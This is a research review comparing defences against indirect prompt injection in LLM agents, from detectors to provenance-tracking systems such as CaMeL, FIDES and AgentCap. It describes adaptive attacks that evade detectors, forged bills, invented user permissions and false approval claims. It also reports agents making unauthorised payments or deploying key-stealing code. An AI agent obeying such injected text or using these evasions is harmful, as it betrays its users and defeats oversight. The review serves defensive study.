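*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on 100 cases in which text in a tool output tries to trigger a harmful tool call. The agents ran on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and the attacker had full access to the agent, the defence and their prompts. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence.

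Three of the eight were detectors. Protect AI's classifier and a language model used as a judge flagged between 34 and 72 per cent of the original injections, but only 0 to 10 per cent of the adapted ones. The third detector flags text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. It caught 65 per cent of attacks containing optimised gibberish, but only about 1 per cent once the attacker also optimised for fluent text.

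With no defence, the original injections succeeded against the Llama agent in only 9 per cent of cases. Much of the later success therefore came from optimising against the agent itself rather than from evading defences. But texts optimised against one defence usually worked better against that defence than texts optimised against another.

### Twelve defences and 500 human attackers

In a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions attacked 12 defences. They used four kinds of method: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, automated search and human red-teaming, in which people try to break a system by hand. More than 500 people took part in the human contest, for $20,000 in prizes. Attacks succeeded about 95 per cent of the time or more against the six defences that rely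 on special prompts or on further training of the model.

The researchers tested the four stand-alone detectors on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Their search program could make up to 800 attempts per scenario and received the detector's score and verdict after each one. The table gives the results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The static attack is a standard AgentDojo template, and the last column is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

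| Detector | Static attack success (%) | Adaptive attack success (%) | Median attempts to first success | Ordinary tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 13 | 74 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 30 | 39 |
| Prompt Guard | 26 | 94 | 21 | 72 |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28 | 90 | 22 | 59 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 46 | 39 |

Prompt Guard and Model Armor had barely reduced the success of the static attack, so their results under adaptive attack show little about the effect of adaptation. PIGuard's result shows much more because it had blocked the static attack completely. It was also the most resistant of the four detectors, but the agent using it completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors' small signs of robustness would survive tuning to an acceptable false-positive rate. The detectors increased the number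 of attempts an attacker needed, but a program can easily make 46 attempts.

The model behind the agent made a large difference. Without a detector, the static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 75 per cent of scenarios. Adding PIGuard reduced the adaptive attack's success rate to 49 per cent. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these figures.

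Human attackers did better than the search program. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent of them. Success rates per submission are harder to interpret. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8 per cent of submissions succeeded with Prompt Guard in place and 9.3 per cent succeeded without it. The detector is very unlikely to have helped the attackers. The contest rewarded the shortest successful text, so participants probably inflated the rate by resubmitting shortened versions of texts that already worked.

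Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking defences by their results, since they used different benchmarks and attacks for different defences. The detectors in the table faced the same scenarios, except that the researchers excluded some of the attacker's goals when testing Protect AI. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The study left out systems that fix their plan before reading outside text, because their design would make the attack fail in most of these scenarios. Several of the researchers had helped design one such system, CaMeL.

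### Two defences with a hidden test

Two of the 12 defences look for the effect of an injection on a model instead of classifying its wording.

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that gives a separate model a secret random string and asks it to repeat the string while ignoring the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the string, the text has probably diverted it, so the detector flags the text. Liu and colleagues trained this model to be easy to divert, using attacks they optimised during training. They reported almost no false alarms and at most 7 per cent of attacks missed. In their own adaptive test, the attacker knew everything except the secret string, and the detector missed at most 6 per cent of attacks except when the user's task and the attacker's task were both to judge the sentiment of a text. In that case, it missed 87 per cent of the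 optimised attacks.

Liu and colleagues explain that when the user's task and the attacker's task are of the same type, the attacker can change the answer by altering the data, without including an instruction. A forged bill with a different account number likewise contains no new instruction, so the model would probably repeat the secret string and the bill would pass the detector.

Liu and colleagues had found Data Sentinel effective when the original and injected tasks were of different types. Nasr and colleagues then broke it with two such tasks, sentiment analysis and spam detection. Their attacker diverted the agent from each task to the other with over 80 per cent accuracy, about the same as with no defence, and evaded the detector every time. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) traces the problem to the known-answer method itself and concludes that neither fine-tuning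 nor adversarial training can easily fix it.

MELON (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the agent twice, the second time with the same tool outputs but with a neutral task, such as summarising the content, in place of the user's request. If a tool call in the first run closely resembles one from the second, MELON treats the call as coming from the tool outputs rather than the user, and stops the agent. Zhu and colleagues reported that, on GPT-4o, this cut the average success rate of four standard attacks from 16 to 0.24 per cent.

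Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded against MELON in 76 per cent of scenarios on Llama-3.3-70B when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and in 95 per cent when the attacker knew how it worked. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the adaptive attack succeeded 89 per cent of the time, although the static attack had never succeeded.

Zhu and colleagues had also given a theoretical guarantee for a version that repeats the second run with *n* different neutral tasks and averages the similarity scores. They bound the chance of missing an attack by exp(−2n(μ − θ)²), where μ is the expected similarity score for attacks and θ is the threshold for raising an alarm. With their example values of μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, 100 runs would miss fewer than one attack in 2,000. But the bound holds only if μ is above θ, and an adaptive attacker tries to lower μ. If μ falls below θ, adding runs makes a miss more likely.

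MELON raised nine false alarms on 97 ordinary tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these are real security risks, not errors, because the agent would be following unverified instructions. Whether they are risks depends on who can edit the list. If only the user can, the agent should follow it, but MELON would still stop it. Data Sentinel has a similar limitation. Liu and colleagues accept that it may flag harmless instructions in the data.

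### Learning from failed attempts

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much an attacker gains by learning from failures. In their 21 scenarios, a model works on text that an attacker partly controls. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. There was no separate detector. The attacker kept a record of earlier rounds, while the defender started afresh each time.

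In Jain and colleagues' contests, the attacker succeeded in the first round 0 to 1 per cent of the time, depending on the defender. Within 15 rounds it succeeded in 7.9 per cent of contests against Opus, 9.5 per cent against GPT-5.4 and 16.8 per cent against Gemini, and the success rate was still rising when the contests ended. Jain and colleagues report slightly higher figures, 8.3 to 19.0 per cent, in their ICML 2026 abstract.

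In a further experiment on three scenarios, an attacker that remembered its earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while one without that memory never succeeded. Both had 15 attempts per contest. The difference came from learning, so the formula for independent attempts would not predict it.

Jain and colleagues also replayed sequences of inputs that had worked. These succeeded again in 67 per cent of trials against the same model but in only 12 per cent against a different one. Testing a model with attacks collected from another may therefore greatly understate the risk to it. An attacker who has to practise on a different model also loses most of the benefit of practising. Someone attacking a widely sold assistant can practise on the same product, but has less chance to do so with a company's private agent. Nasr and colleagues' generous feedback is therefore realistic for the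 widely sold assistant and less so for the private agent.

Newer models resist attacks better, but their resistance still falls as attackers make more attempts. The most robust model in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87 per cent of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries and 66 per cent when the attacker used its full budget.

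### Could a better detector have caught these attacks?

Nasr and colleagues argue that many successful injections were "not obviously harmful" and did not clearly try to override the user's instructions. A detector could not flag such texts, especially out of context, without raising many more false alarms on ordinary ones. If so, attackers are already writing injections that a detector can hardly distinguish from honest text, which would support the argument that a text's authority depends on its source.

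The experiments don't establish that much. Nasr and colleagues did not lower the detectors' thresholds to measure how many false alarms it would take to catch the successful injections. Three of the four detectors are small classifiers trained on known attacks, and Biswas found that classifiers of this kind miss plain commands that a larger model ranks as suspicious. The search program also needed only to find a text that one particular detector would pass, and another detector might have flagged that text as odd. Many of the published examples ask for actions unrelated to the user's task, such as an email to a stranger, and several address the assistant directly. Legitimate calendar entries seldom do either.

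A more direct test would pair each successful injection with a genuine notice from someone entitled to make the same request, then check whether any classifier or expert reader could tell them apart. Nasr and colleagues did not build such pairs. They also left out AgentDojo's banking tasks, which they considered less realistic, so their results don't cover forged bills, where it is easiest to imitate a genuine notice closely.

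The failures show that these classifiers are weak and that attackers can find the weaknesses quickly. The claim that no classifier could do much better depends on the text-only bound and on how closely attackers can imitate honest documents.

Adaptive attacks suggest that detectors push attackers to imitate legitimate text more closely. Attackers have a reason to drop any feature that a detector penalises. For example, Zhan and colleagues replaced gibberish with fluent text to get past the perplexity filter. But the text must still persuade the agent to act, and subtler text may be less persuasive, which may be why PIGuard with GPT-5 Mini resisted attacks in half the scenarios. This limit matters much less when the user has asked the agent to pay whatever a bill demands, because the agent then needs no persuading.

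### Detectors published since

No newer detector appears to have passed an adaptive test run by anyone but its makers, partly because few detectors have faced such a test.

*AlignSentinel* (2026) presents a detector with a separate category for "misaligned" instructions, and reports that it missed only a slightly larger share of attacks when they were optimised against it. This is encouraging, but Data Sentinel also did well in nearly all of its makers' adaptive tests before Nasr and colleagues broke it. An attack can also fail because it is weak. In *RAISED* (2026), which describes a way of training the agent's own model, an automated attack tool made no progress against the trained model because it never received a useful signal to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness.

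*AutoDojo* considers training a detector on the benchmark's own injections to strengthen it. This would help against those injections, but the benchmark would then search for new ones that the detector misses, because "the attacker always moves last". This argument holds only if there is always another injection to find, which may not be true where honest and injected texts differ reliably. Defenders can also update a detector after an attack, as spam filters do, but the first victims will already have lost their money.

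The most robust defences in AutoDojo's tests were CaMeL and ROPE, which restrict where the arguments of a tool call may come from. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as an open question whether such defences would withstand a strong attacker who targets them.

One kind of content check did hold up in an adaptive test, though its makers ran the test themselves. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model protected by one of nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user received it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a program can search for a secret it was given in advance, whoever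 asked for it and however they worded the request. It can't catch a forged bill the same way, because the attacker's account number isn't known in advance.

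## Does a detector that also reads the user's request get around the argument?

A detector that also reads the user's request gets around the argument when that request rules out the injected action. If the user asked only for a summary of her mail, the detector can stop a payment even if the email requesting it looks ordinary. But her request doesn't help when it leaves the decision to a document. If she told the agent to pay whatever amount is on a bill, a genuine bill and a forged one fit her request equally well.

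### Which text is the user's?

A detector that compares text with the user's request has to know which text is the request. The harness identifies it by passing the user's words in a separate field. If a stranger could write in that field, the detector would treat a payment he asked for as what the user wanted. A context-aware detector therefore relies on one piece of provenance as well as the text itself: the boundary between the user's words and everyone else's, which most harnesses already record.

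Fei and colleagues proved that the text-only bound still applies, even with that boundary, when the user has asked the agent to pay the bill in a file.

### Giving the detector the user's task

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes a small classifier called CAD that scores each sentence of a tool output.

1. An embedding model turns the sentence into a vector.
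2. The same model turns the user's request and the whole document into a vector, once with the sentence and once without it. The difference between the two measures what the sentence adds in that context.
3. The classifier reads the sentence's own vector together with this difference and scores the sentence.
4. The harness deletes every sentence that scores above a threshold and passes the rest to the agent.

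The table gives results, in per cent, for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. The AgentDyn benchmark has longer tasks than AgentDojo and includes tools and attack goals that CAD's training data did not cover.

| Benchmark | Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 65.8 | 59.6 | 52.5 |
| AgentDojo | Prompt Guard 2 | 62.6 | 56.1 | 49.7 |
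| AgentDojo | PIGuard | 44.5 | 0.0 | 26.7 |
| AgentDojo | CAD | 57.6 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| AgentDyn | None | 46.7 | 50.0 | 35.1 |
| AgentDyn | Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7 | 48.4 | 35.6 |
| AgentDyn | PIGuard | 20.0 | 4.2 | 17.8 |
| AgentDyn | CAD | 36.7 | 3.5 | 8.6 |

CAD did much better than the two text-only detectors under adaptive attack, and the agent lost fewer tasks with it than with PIGuard. Adding paraphrased attacks to CAD's training data reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on AgentDojo to zero, with a modest drop in completed tasks. The adaptive attacks came from AutoDojo, which Ma and Vorobeychik helped to write, so this is again a test of a detector by its own makers.

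Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik acknowledge that when an instruction is part of a sentence the task needs, CAD has to delete the whole sentence to remove it. The false account number in a forged bill is in such a sentence.

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) checks the proposed action as well as the text. When an agent is about to do something risky, the detector uses a model's attention weights to find the three passages of outside text that most influenced the action. A second model reads those passages, a summary of the user's task, the action and a list of rules, and decides whether the passages contain an injection. On AgentDojo this cut attack success from 22 per cent to at most 1 per cent, and the agent completed 71 per cent of ordinary tasks, down from 73. On AgentDyn no attack succeeded, and an agent using GPT-4o completed 48.3 per cent of ordinary tasks. Each check took about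 eight seconds, so Wang and colleagues suggest running it only before high-risk actions.

One suggested rule exempts legitimate instructions in outside text. If the user asked the agent to read an email from Alice, for example, the monitor should not count instructions from Alice's email as injections. This is a sensible rule about sources, but the monitor has to infer from the text which instructions are Alice's, so a stranger who signs as Alice could get instructions past it. The harness could instead give the monitor a sender address that the mail system has verified, but then the monitor would be applying an authority rule to a record of sources.

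### Checking each action against the user's messages

*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an instruction serves the user's goals instead of whether it is harmful. A language model extracts every instruction from the user's messages and stores them as the user's tasks. It then extracts the instructions in tool outputs and in the agent's own plans, and scores from 0 to 1 how much each one contributes to each user task. If an instruction's scores add up to zero, the system treats it as misaligned. It blocks misaligned tool calls and reminds the agent what the user asked for.

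With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, this reduced the success of the standard attack from 47.7 to 2.1 per cent. The share of tasks completed under attack rose from 50 to 70 per cent, because the agent was no longer being diverted. Most of the remaining successful attacks were in banking, where the rate was 6.3 per cent, against 1.4 per cent or less in the other three settings. One likely reason is that an attacker's request for a payment resembles what a banking customer might ask for. The test also passes any instruction that contributes even slightly to one of the user's tasks. Jia and colleagues ran each task once and used only fixed attacks.

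In one example, the user says "Complete my to-do list tasks", and the list contains instructions to pay the electricity bill and buy groceries. Task Shield should allow both because they serve the request, but MELON, which reruns the agent without the user's request, stopped the agent in cases like this.

It can be hard to tell what a request covers, even when nobody has forged anything. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 scenarios in which a user lets the agent handle one kind of request from a particular sender, and the sender later asks for something else. The table shows how often three agents carried out the out-of-scope request, with and without a history of up to ten legitimate requests.

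| Agent's model | Without history (%) | With history (%) |
|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 29.9 | 7.0 |
| gemini-3-pro | 32.2 | 24.2 |
| gpt-5.4 | 36.2 | 24.5 |

All three still carried out more than 91 per cent of in-scope requests. They were agents rather than separate judges, but a judge reading the same casual permission would have to make the same inference. A user can make the inference easier by stating the limits of her permission, as the principals did in the earlier scenarios about outside contact.

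### Asking what caused the action

Causal attribution tests whether outside text caused the agent's action, regardless of what the text looks like. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that in legitimate use the user's request drives the action and outside text only supplies facts, while in an attack the outside text drives the action.

1. The agent proposes a tool call.
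2. AttriGuard rewrites the tool outputs to weaken anything that might steer the agent, while trying to keep the facts the task needs. It makes several versions, from lightly to heavily weakened.
3. The agent's model chooses again, with the weakened outputs in place of the originals. AttriGuard keeps the earlier actions in the history fixed, so that the two runs can't drift apart for unrelated reasons.
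4. If the model proposes essentially the same call, AttriGuard lets the original go ahead. If the call disappears or changes substantially, AttriGuard blocks it.

Unlike MELON, which removes the user's request and looks for calls that remain, AttriGuard keeps the request and looks for calls that disappear. No fixed attack succeeded against it across four models and two benchmarks. With AttriGuard, agents completed about 3 per cent fewer ordinary tasks and used about twice as many tokens. In an adaptive test modelled on that of Nasr et al., attacks on Gemini 2.5 succeeded 6.6 per cent of the time against AttriGuard and 29.5 to 82.0 per cent of the time against the other defences. He et al., who developed AttriGuard, ran this test and state that the defence is not provably robust.

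*CausalArmor* (2026) measures influence as a number. It removes the user's request from the input and measures how much support the proposed action loses, then does the same for each piece of untrusted text. The difference between the two gives a margin:

margin = support from the user's request − support from untrusted text

A low margin counts as a sign of attack.

### Influence is not authority

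Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number, and the agent looks the number up. The user chose Alice and the tool supplied only the number, but the agent can't make the payment unless the tool's answer influences it. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Influence Is Not Authority* that causal signals therefore make legitimate tool use look like an attack.

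Ahad and colleagues tested this with 24 matched cases. In one version of each case, the user supplies a required value, such as the account number. In the other, a legitimate tool supplies the same value. The permission, the action and its effect are the same in both versions. They had to reconstruct CausalArmor's margin because they had no released code for the part they examined. They computed it with a Llama model and a Gemma model.

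Moving the value from the user to the tool lowered the margin in all 24 cases with both models. With Llama, support from the user's request fell by 0.43 on average and support from the tool rose by 0.75, so the margin fell by 1.18. With Gemma, the margin fell by 1.01. An unauthorised version of the action, such as a payment to someone else, lowered the margin by a further 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma. The margin therefore carries information about attacks, but on average the harmless move changed it more than the loss of authorisation did.

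The next table shows how often each guardrail flagged or blocked authorised and unauthorised actions. The first two rows use a threshold at which the margin never flags a harmless case.

| Guardrail | Authorised actions stopped | Unauthorised actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Margin, Llama | 0 of 48 | 12 of 48 |
| Margin, Gemma | 0 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| AgentWatcher, outside text agrees with the user | 4 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
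| AgentWatcher, outside text conflicts with the user | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| AttriGuard | 113 of 240 | 87 of 240 |

AgentWatcher probably flagged every action in the conflict condition because it checks whether the text that influenced an action contains an injection, and conflicting text resembles an injection even when the agent is about to do what the user asked. In a separate test on 200 inputs, AgentWatcher cut attack success from 16 per cent to zero but also cut task completion from 60 to 28 per cent.

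AttriGuard's result depends on how it routes calls. A call that exactly matches the one from the second run goes ahead without review. This happened to 138 of the 240 unauthorised calls but only 70 of the authorised ones. Of the calls that did reach review, AttriGuard blocked 85 per cent of the unauthorised ones and 66 per cent of the authorised ones. The overall difference in blocking is too uncertain to show that AttriGuard treats authorised actions worse, but there is no sign that it treats them better. Ahad and colleagues state in their abstract that this kind of guardrail allowed every harmless run, which is hard to reconcile with the 113 authorised actions that were blocked.

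The cases are constructed and deliberately include tool use that confuses a causal signal. When the same researchers ran AttriGuard end to end on 14 natural tasks with conflicting outside text, it cut the unauthorised outcome from 24.3 to 2.9 per cent of runs. It blocked 13 unauthorised actions, and after 12 of those blocks the agent completed the task as the user had authorised. It also blocked nine authorised actions, and the agent recovered from none of those blocks. AttriGuard is useful against attacks, but the account number example shows why a measure of influence can't replace a permission.

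### Invented permission

An attacker can also try to mislead the agent about what the user asked for. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this on their email assistant, running on claude-sonnet-4-6, with users who had asked only for something like a summary. An attacking model with access to the assistant's system prompt wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a message, and revised them after each failure. It had three series of up to 15 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. The attack succeeded in 96.7 per cent of cases, against 0.67 per cent for the unrevised emails, and the attacker's first email was enough in 61.4 per cent.

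The most common method was to invent an earlier message in which the user gave permission and quote it in the email. The assistant called the unrevised version of one email an injection, but after reading the revised version, it reasoned that the user had "explicitly stated" the permission. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, in 63.3 per cent of cases on gpt-5.4 and 92.6 per cent on gemini-3-pro.

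This experiment had no separate judge between the assistant and its mail tool, and one could have made a large difference. Suppose a judge reads only the proposed action and what the user typed into her message box. She typed a request for a summary, and the invented message isn't there, so the judge has no reason to let the assistant send the email. A judge that also reads the email containing the invented message might accept the quotation, as the assistant did. The judge that reads less is harder to fool, but it would also refuse a reply that the user really had approved in an earlier email. To allow the genuine approval and refuse the invented one, the system needs a record of which messages she sent.

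*They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act* (Sidot, 2026) describes a case with no individual user request for a detector to read. Five agents on five models handled software changes, from reading an outsider's feature request to writing, scanning, reviewing and deploying the code. The outsider asked for a feature that would send the company's secret keys to an outside address, but described it as routine monitoring and claimed that the company had already approved it. The scanning agent passed about 80 per cent of the resulting code changes. The reviewing agents cited the false approval in their approval notes, even though they had identified what the code would send.

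With the scanner in place, 4 of 40 runs deployed the harmful code when the request falsely claimed approval, compared with 2 of 40 when it did not. When Sidot removed the scanner, the rate with the false approval rose to between 35 and 55 per cent, so the scanner still helped. A pattern-based check flagged none of the 40 runs because the code had no unusual form. Asking the scanner to explain its assessment raised its blocking rate from 20 to 44 per cent when it was working on the assumption that it was the only control, but had no effect when the assumption was that others would check too.

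The study used a single invented scenario. Sidot works for Senthex, whose firewall recorded the runs. Sidot concludes that a control based on provenance would have stopped the attack, but did not test one. Such a control would need to check the claimed approval against the company's own record of security reviews, which the outsider can't edit. Labeling the request as external would not be enough, because the pipeline exists to act on outsiders' requests.

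### When only the payee is false

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies injections by how they relate to the user's task. An on-topic injection concerns the same subject as the task. A content-only injection keeps the agent's sequence of actions but changes their details, such as the recipient or the amount. A forged bill that differs from the genuine one only in its account number is both on-topic and content-only.

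Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, and the file holds this forged bill. The designs above would probably all let the payment through:

- CAD scores a sentence that belongs in a bill and fits the request.
- AgentWatcher looks for instructions that take control away from the user's task, and the forged bill contains none.
- Task Shield finds that paying the bill serves the user's goal.
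- AttriGuard either keeps the account number as a fact, in which case both runs pay the attacker, or removes it, in which case it would block genuine bills too.

He and colleagues exclude cases in which the user lets text that an attacker can edit fully determine an action or a critical detail of it. The exclusion is reasonable, because their method has no way to decide such cases. But their attack success rates, zero for fixed attacks and 6.6 per cent for adaptive ones, therefore don't cover these cases. Chang and colleagues sorted the attacks in nine benchmarks and found that most of the benchmarks cover only a small part of the range, so a low attack success rate may be little evidence that a defence stops forged details.

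How much the approach can settle depends on how much the user's own words fix.

| What the user tells the agent | What her words settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise my mail | The agent should not pay or write to anyone | Whether the emails are truthful |
| Pay $80 to an account number she types | The payee and the amount | Nothing about the payment |
| Pay the electricity bill in this file | One payment, to the electricity company | Whether the account belongs to the company |
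| Send my accountant what his email asks for, for the March accounts | Only documents for the March accounts | Whether the accountant wrote the email |
| Complete the to-do list | Very little | Who can add items to the list |

A request can also narrow the choices without settling which one is right. In an example from He and colleagues, the user tells the agent to read a web page and email Alice if the page is in English and Bob if it isn't. The request rules out an email to Carol, and a good judge could enforce that. But someone who controls the page and wants the email to go to Bob only has to write the page in French.

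Users' requests often leave out details the agent needs, at least in benchmarks. Ahad and colleagues examined 29 sensitive actions, such as payments and messages, in harmless benchmark tasks. The user had fully stated the key value in 8 of them and partly stated it in 10. In the other 11, the agent had to get the value from a tool. Those actions are safe if the value comes from a contact list that only the user can edit, but exposed if it comes from a stranger's email, and a detector can't tell from the user's request which source the agent used.

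## How can an agent system track where authority comes from, and does it stop attacks?

An agent system can track authority by recording where each piece of data came from and having ordinary program code check that record before each tool call. In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, most systems of this kind let through 5 per cent of attacks or fewer, while at least 40 per cent succeeded against undefended agents. The defences usually also reduced the number of ordinary tasks that agents completed.

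The banking example shows how the designs differ. The user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file where a stranger has added a request to pay a different account.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and others, has a model turn the user's request into a short program before the agent reads any outside text. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line, records the sources of every value, and checks them against a policy before each tool call.

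The program still has to get the account number out of the file. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, proposed by Willison, in which a second, quarantined model reads the file. This model has no tools, and the system can restrict its answer to a fixed form, such as one account number and one amount. The table shows how the bill moves through such a system.

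| Step | What happens | What the interpreter holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planning model writes a program: read the file, extract the payee and amount, pay | The program, which comes from the user's request |
| 2 | The interpreter runs the file-reading tool | The bill's text, with the file as its source |
| 3 | The quarantined model extracts the payment details, and the planted request misleads it | The stranger's account number, with the file as its source |
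| 4 | The program reaches the payment, and the policy accepts payees only from the user or her saved contacts | A refused payment |

The planted request could not add a step, because the program existed before any model read the file. It could still change a value, so the system also needs the check in step 4. If the policy accepted payees from the file, the interpreter would pay the stranger.

This design assumes that the user's request, the planning model, the interpreter, the source records and the policy are sound. If they are, outside text cannot cause a tool call that the program doesn't contain, and a value reaches a tool only if the policy permits its source.

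*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares its own design with CaMeL on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, while 40 per cent succeeded against an undefended agent. However, CaMeL reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 79 to 53 per cent and took about nine times as long per task.

A plan fixed in advance suits only some requests. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls is right whatever the data contains. Paying a bill can be data-independent if a quarantined model extracts the details, but completing a to-do list is not, because the list determines which tools the agent needs.

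### Labels that spread through the context

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, attaches a label to every message, tool result and argument. The simplest label is either trusted or untrusted. When a model produces something from several inputs, the output receives the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the most restrictive label among them:

label(output) = label(input 1) ⊔ label(input 2) ⊔ … ⊔ label(input *n*)

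If any input to a language model is untrusted, its whole output counts as untrusted. The rule is this cautious because nobody can reliably tell which inputs the model used.

A label can also list the people who could have written a piece of data. The join is the union of the lists, because anyone listed could have influenced the result. For secrecy, the label lists the permitted readers and the join is the intersection. If the user, her accountant and her lawyer may read one document, and the user, her accountant and her bank may read another, only the user and her accountant may read a summary of both.

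The next table shows the labels when an ordinary agent with this tracking handles the bill. The policy requires any consequential call, such as a payment, to be labeled trusted.

| Step | Event | Label of the new item | Label of the whole context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks the agent to pay the bill | Trusted | Trusted |
| 2 | The model requests the file-reading tool | Trusted | Trusted |
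| 3 | The tool returns the bill and the planted request | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| 4 | The model requests a payment to the stranger | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| 5 | The policy engine finds an untrusted label on a payment and refuses the call | None | Untrusted |

The payment request is untrusted because the model had read the bill when it made the request. An honest bill would have produced the same labels and refusal. Every later payment in the session would fail too, even one the user explicitly requested, because the context stays untrusted.

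FIDES limits this spread by storing untrusted results in variables. After step 3, the planning model receives only the variable's name, so its context stays trusted. It can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model extract something from it. It can also read the variable's contents, but its context then becomes untrusted. If it doesn't read them, the decision to pay in step 4 is trusted, but the payee is untrusted because it came from the variable.

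The policy can treat the two separately. Costa and colleagues give the example of a message whose recipient must be trusted but whose text may come from a web search. A similar payment policy could let the agent take the amount from the bill and pay a company whose account the user supplied, while refusing a payee that appears only in the bill.

FIDES also lets the planning model send a quarantined model a yes-or-no question about hidden text, such as whether the bill is overdue. The label on the answer records that it carries only one bit of information, and a policy may allow that much untrusted influence. Whoever wrote that text can still determine the answer, but can't use it to supply an account number. Costa and colleagues did not include this feature in their AgentDojo tests.

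They assume that the user's messages, the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the choice of models are trustworthy. They prove explicit secrecy, meaning that confidential data does not flow directly to places an outsider can observe. An outsider might still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order.

With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 AgentDojo attacks succeeded. With FIDES and its policies, Costa and colleagues counted none. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three, which they attributed to problems such as the benchmark counting a call that the policy had blocked as a success. Averaged over the four environments, the agent completed 50 per cent of ordinary tasks with FIDES, 84 per cent with no checks, and 42 per cent with labels and policies but no variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the advantage from the variables grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

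The zero is partly due to how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it, so the labels matched the benchmark's attacks by design. Developers of a real system would have to work out which fields a stranger can write to.

In one task, the user asked the agent to change her password if any transaction looked suspicious. The agent noticed a large transaction and changed the password without opening the payment's subject line. FIDES allowed this because it treated amounts as trusted. But anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount, so a stranger could trigger the change.

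### Permissions for a task or a single call

Progent, which blocked the transfer in the earlier question about March spending, takes its permissions from the user's request. DRIFT, a related system, also starts from the request. It plans a minimal sequence of tool calls and a checklist for each call's arguments, then checks each call as the agent proposes it.

Wang and colleagues point out that both systems check whether a value meets a constraint but not where it came from. A rule might limit the amount and require a well-formed account number, but the stranger's account number would also be well formed.

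*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that also checks the source. It issues a separate permission for each call as a signed token, much like the capabilities that Hardy recommended. In its banking policy, a payment token is valid for one payment within 30 seconds. The agent must already have permission to check the balance and must declare an approved purpose. The policy also protects the recipient argument, so its value must be supported by a trusted source.

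If the policy labels the contents of files as untrusted, the bill goes through these steps:

1. The user types her request, and AgentCap records her words as trusted.
2. The agent obtains a token and reads the file. AgentCap records the text, including the stranger's account number, as untrusted.
3. The agent obtains permission to check the balance.
4. The agent requests a token to pay the stranger and declares that the purpose is to pay a bill. The purpose is on the approved list, but the account number appears only in untrusted text.
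5. AgentCap refuses the token and logs the reason. The gateway in front of the bank forwards no payment without a token.

If the user had typed the account number herself, AgentCap would have issued the token, even if the same number appeared in the file. The declared purpose adds little protection here, because the model supplies it and an injection can influence the model.

AgentCap guarantees that a call reaches a tool only if the call satisfies the policy. This guarantee requires trusting the policy, the labels, the signing keys and the code that issues and checks tokens, but not the model.

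With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate from 45.6 to 5.1 per cent. With GPT-5.4 it reduced the rate from 33.2 per cent to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by 7.2 percentage points. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test once. They wrote the policies before the tests, using the benchmark's tool and task descriptions. A company would have less information to base its policies on, because it doesn't have a list of everything its users will ask.

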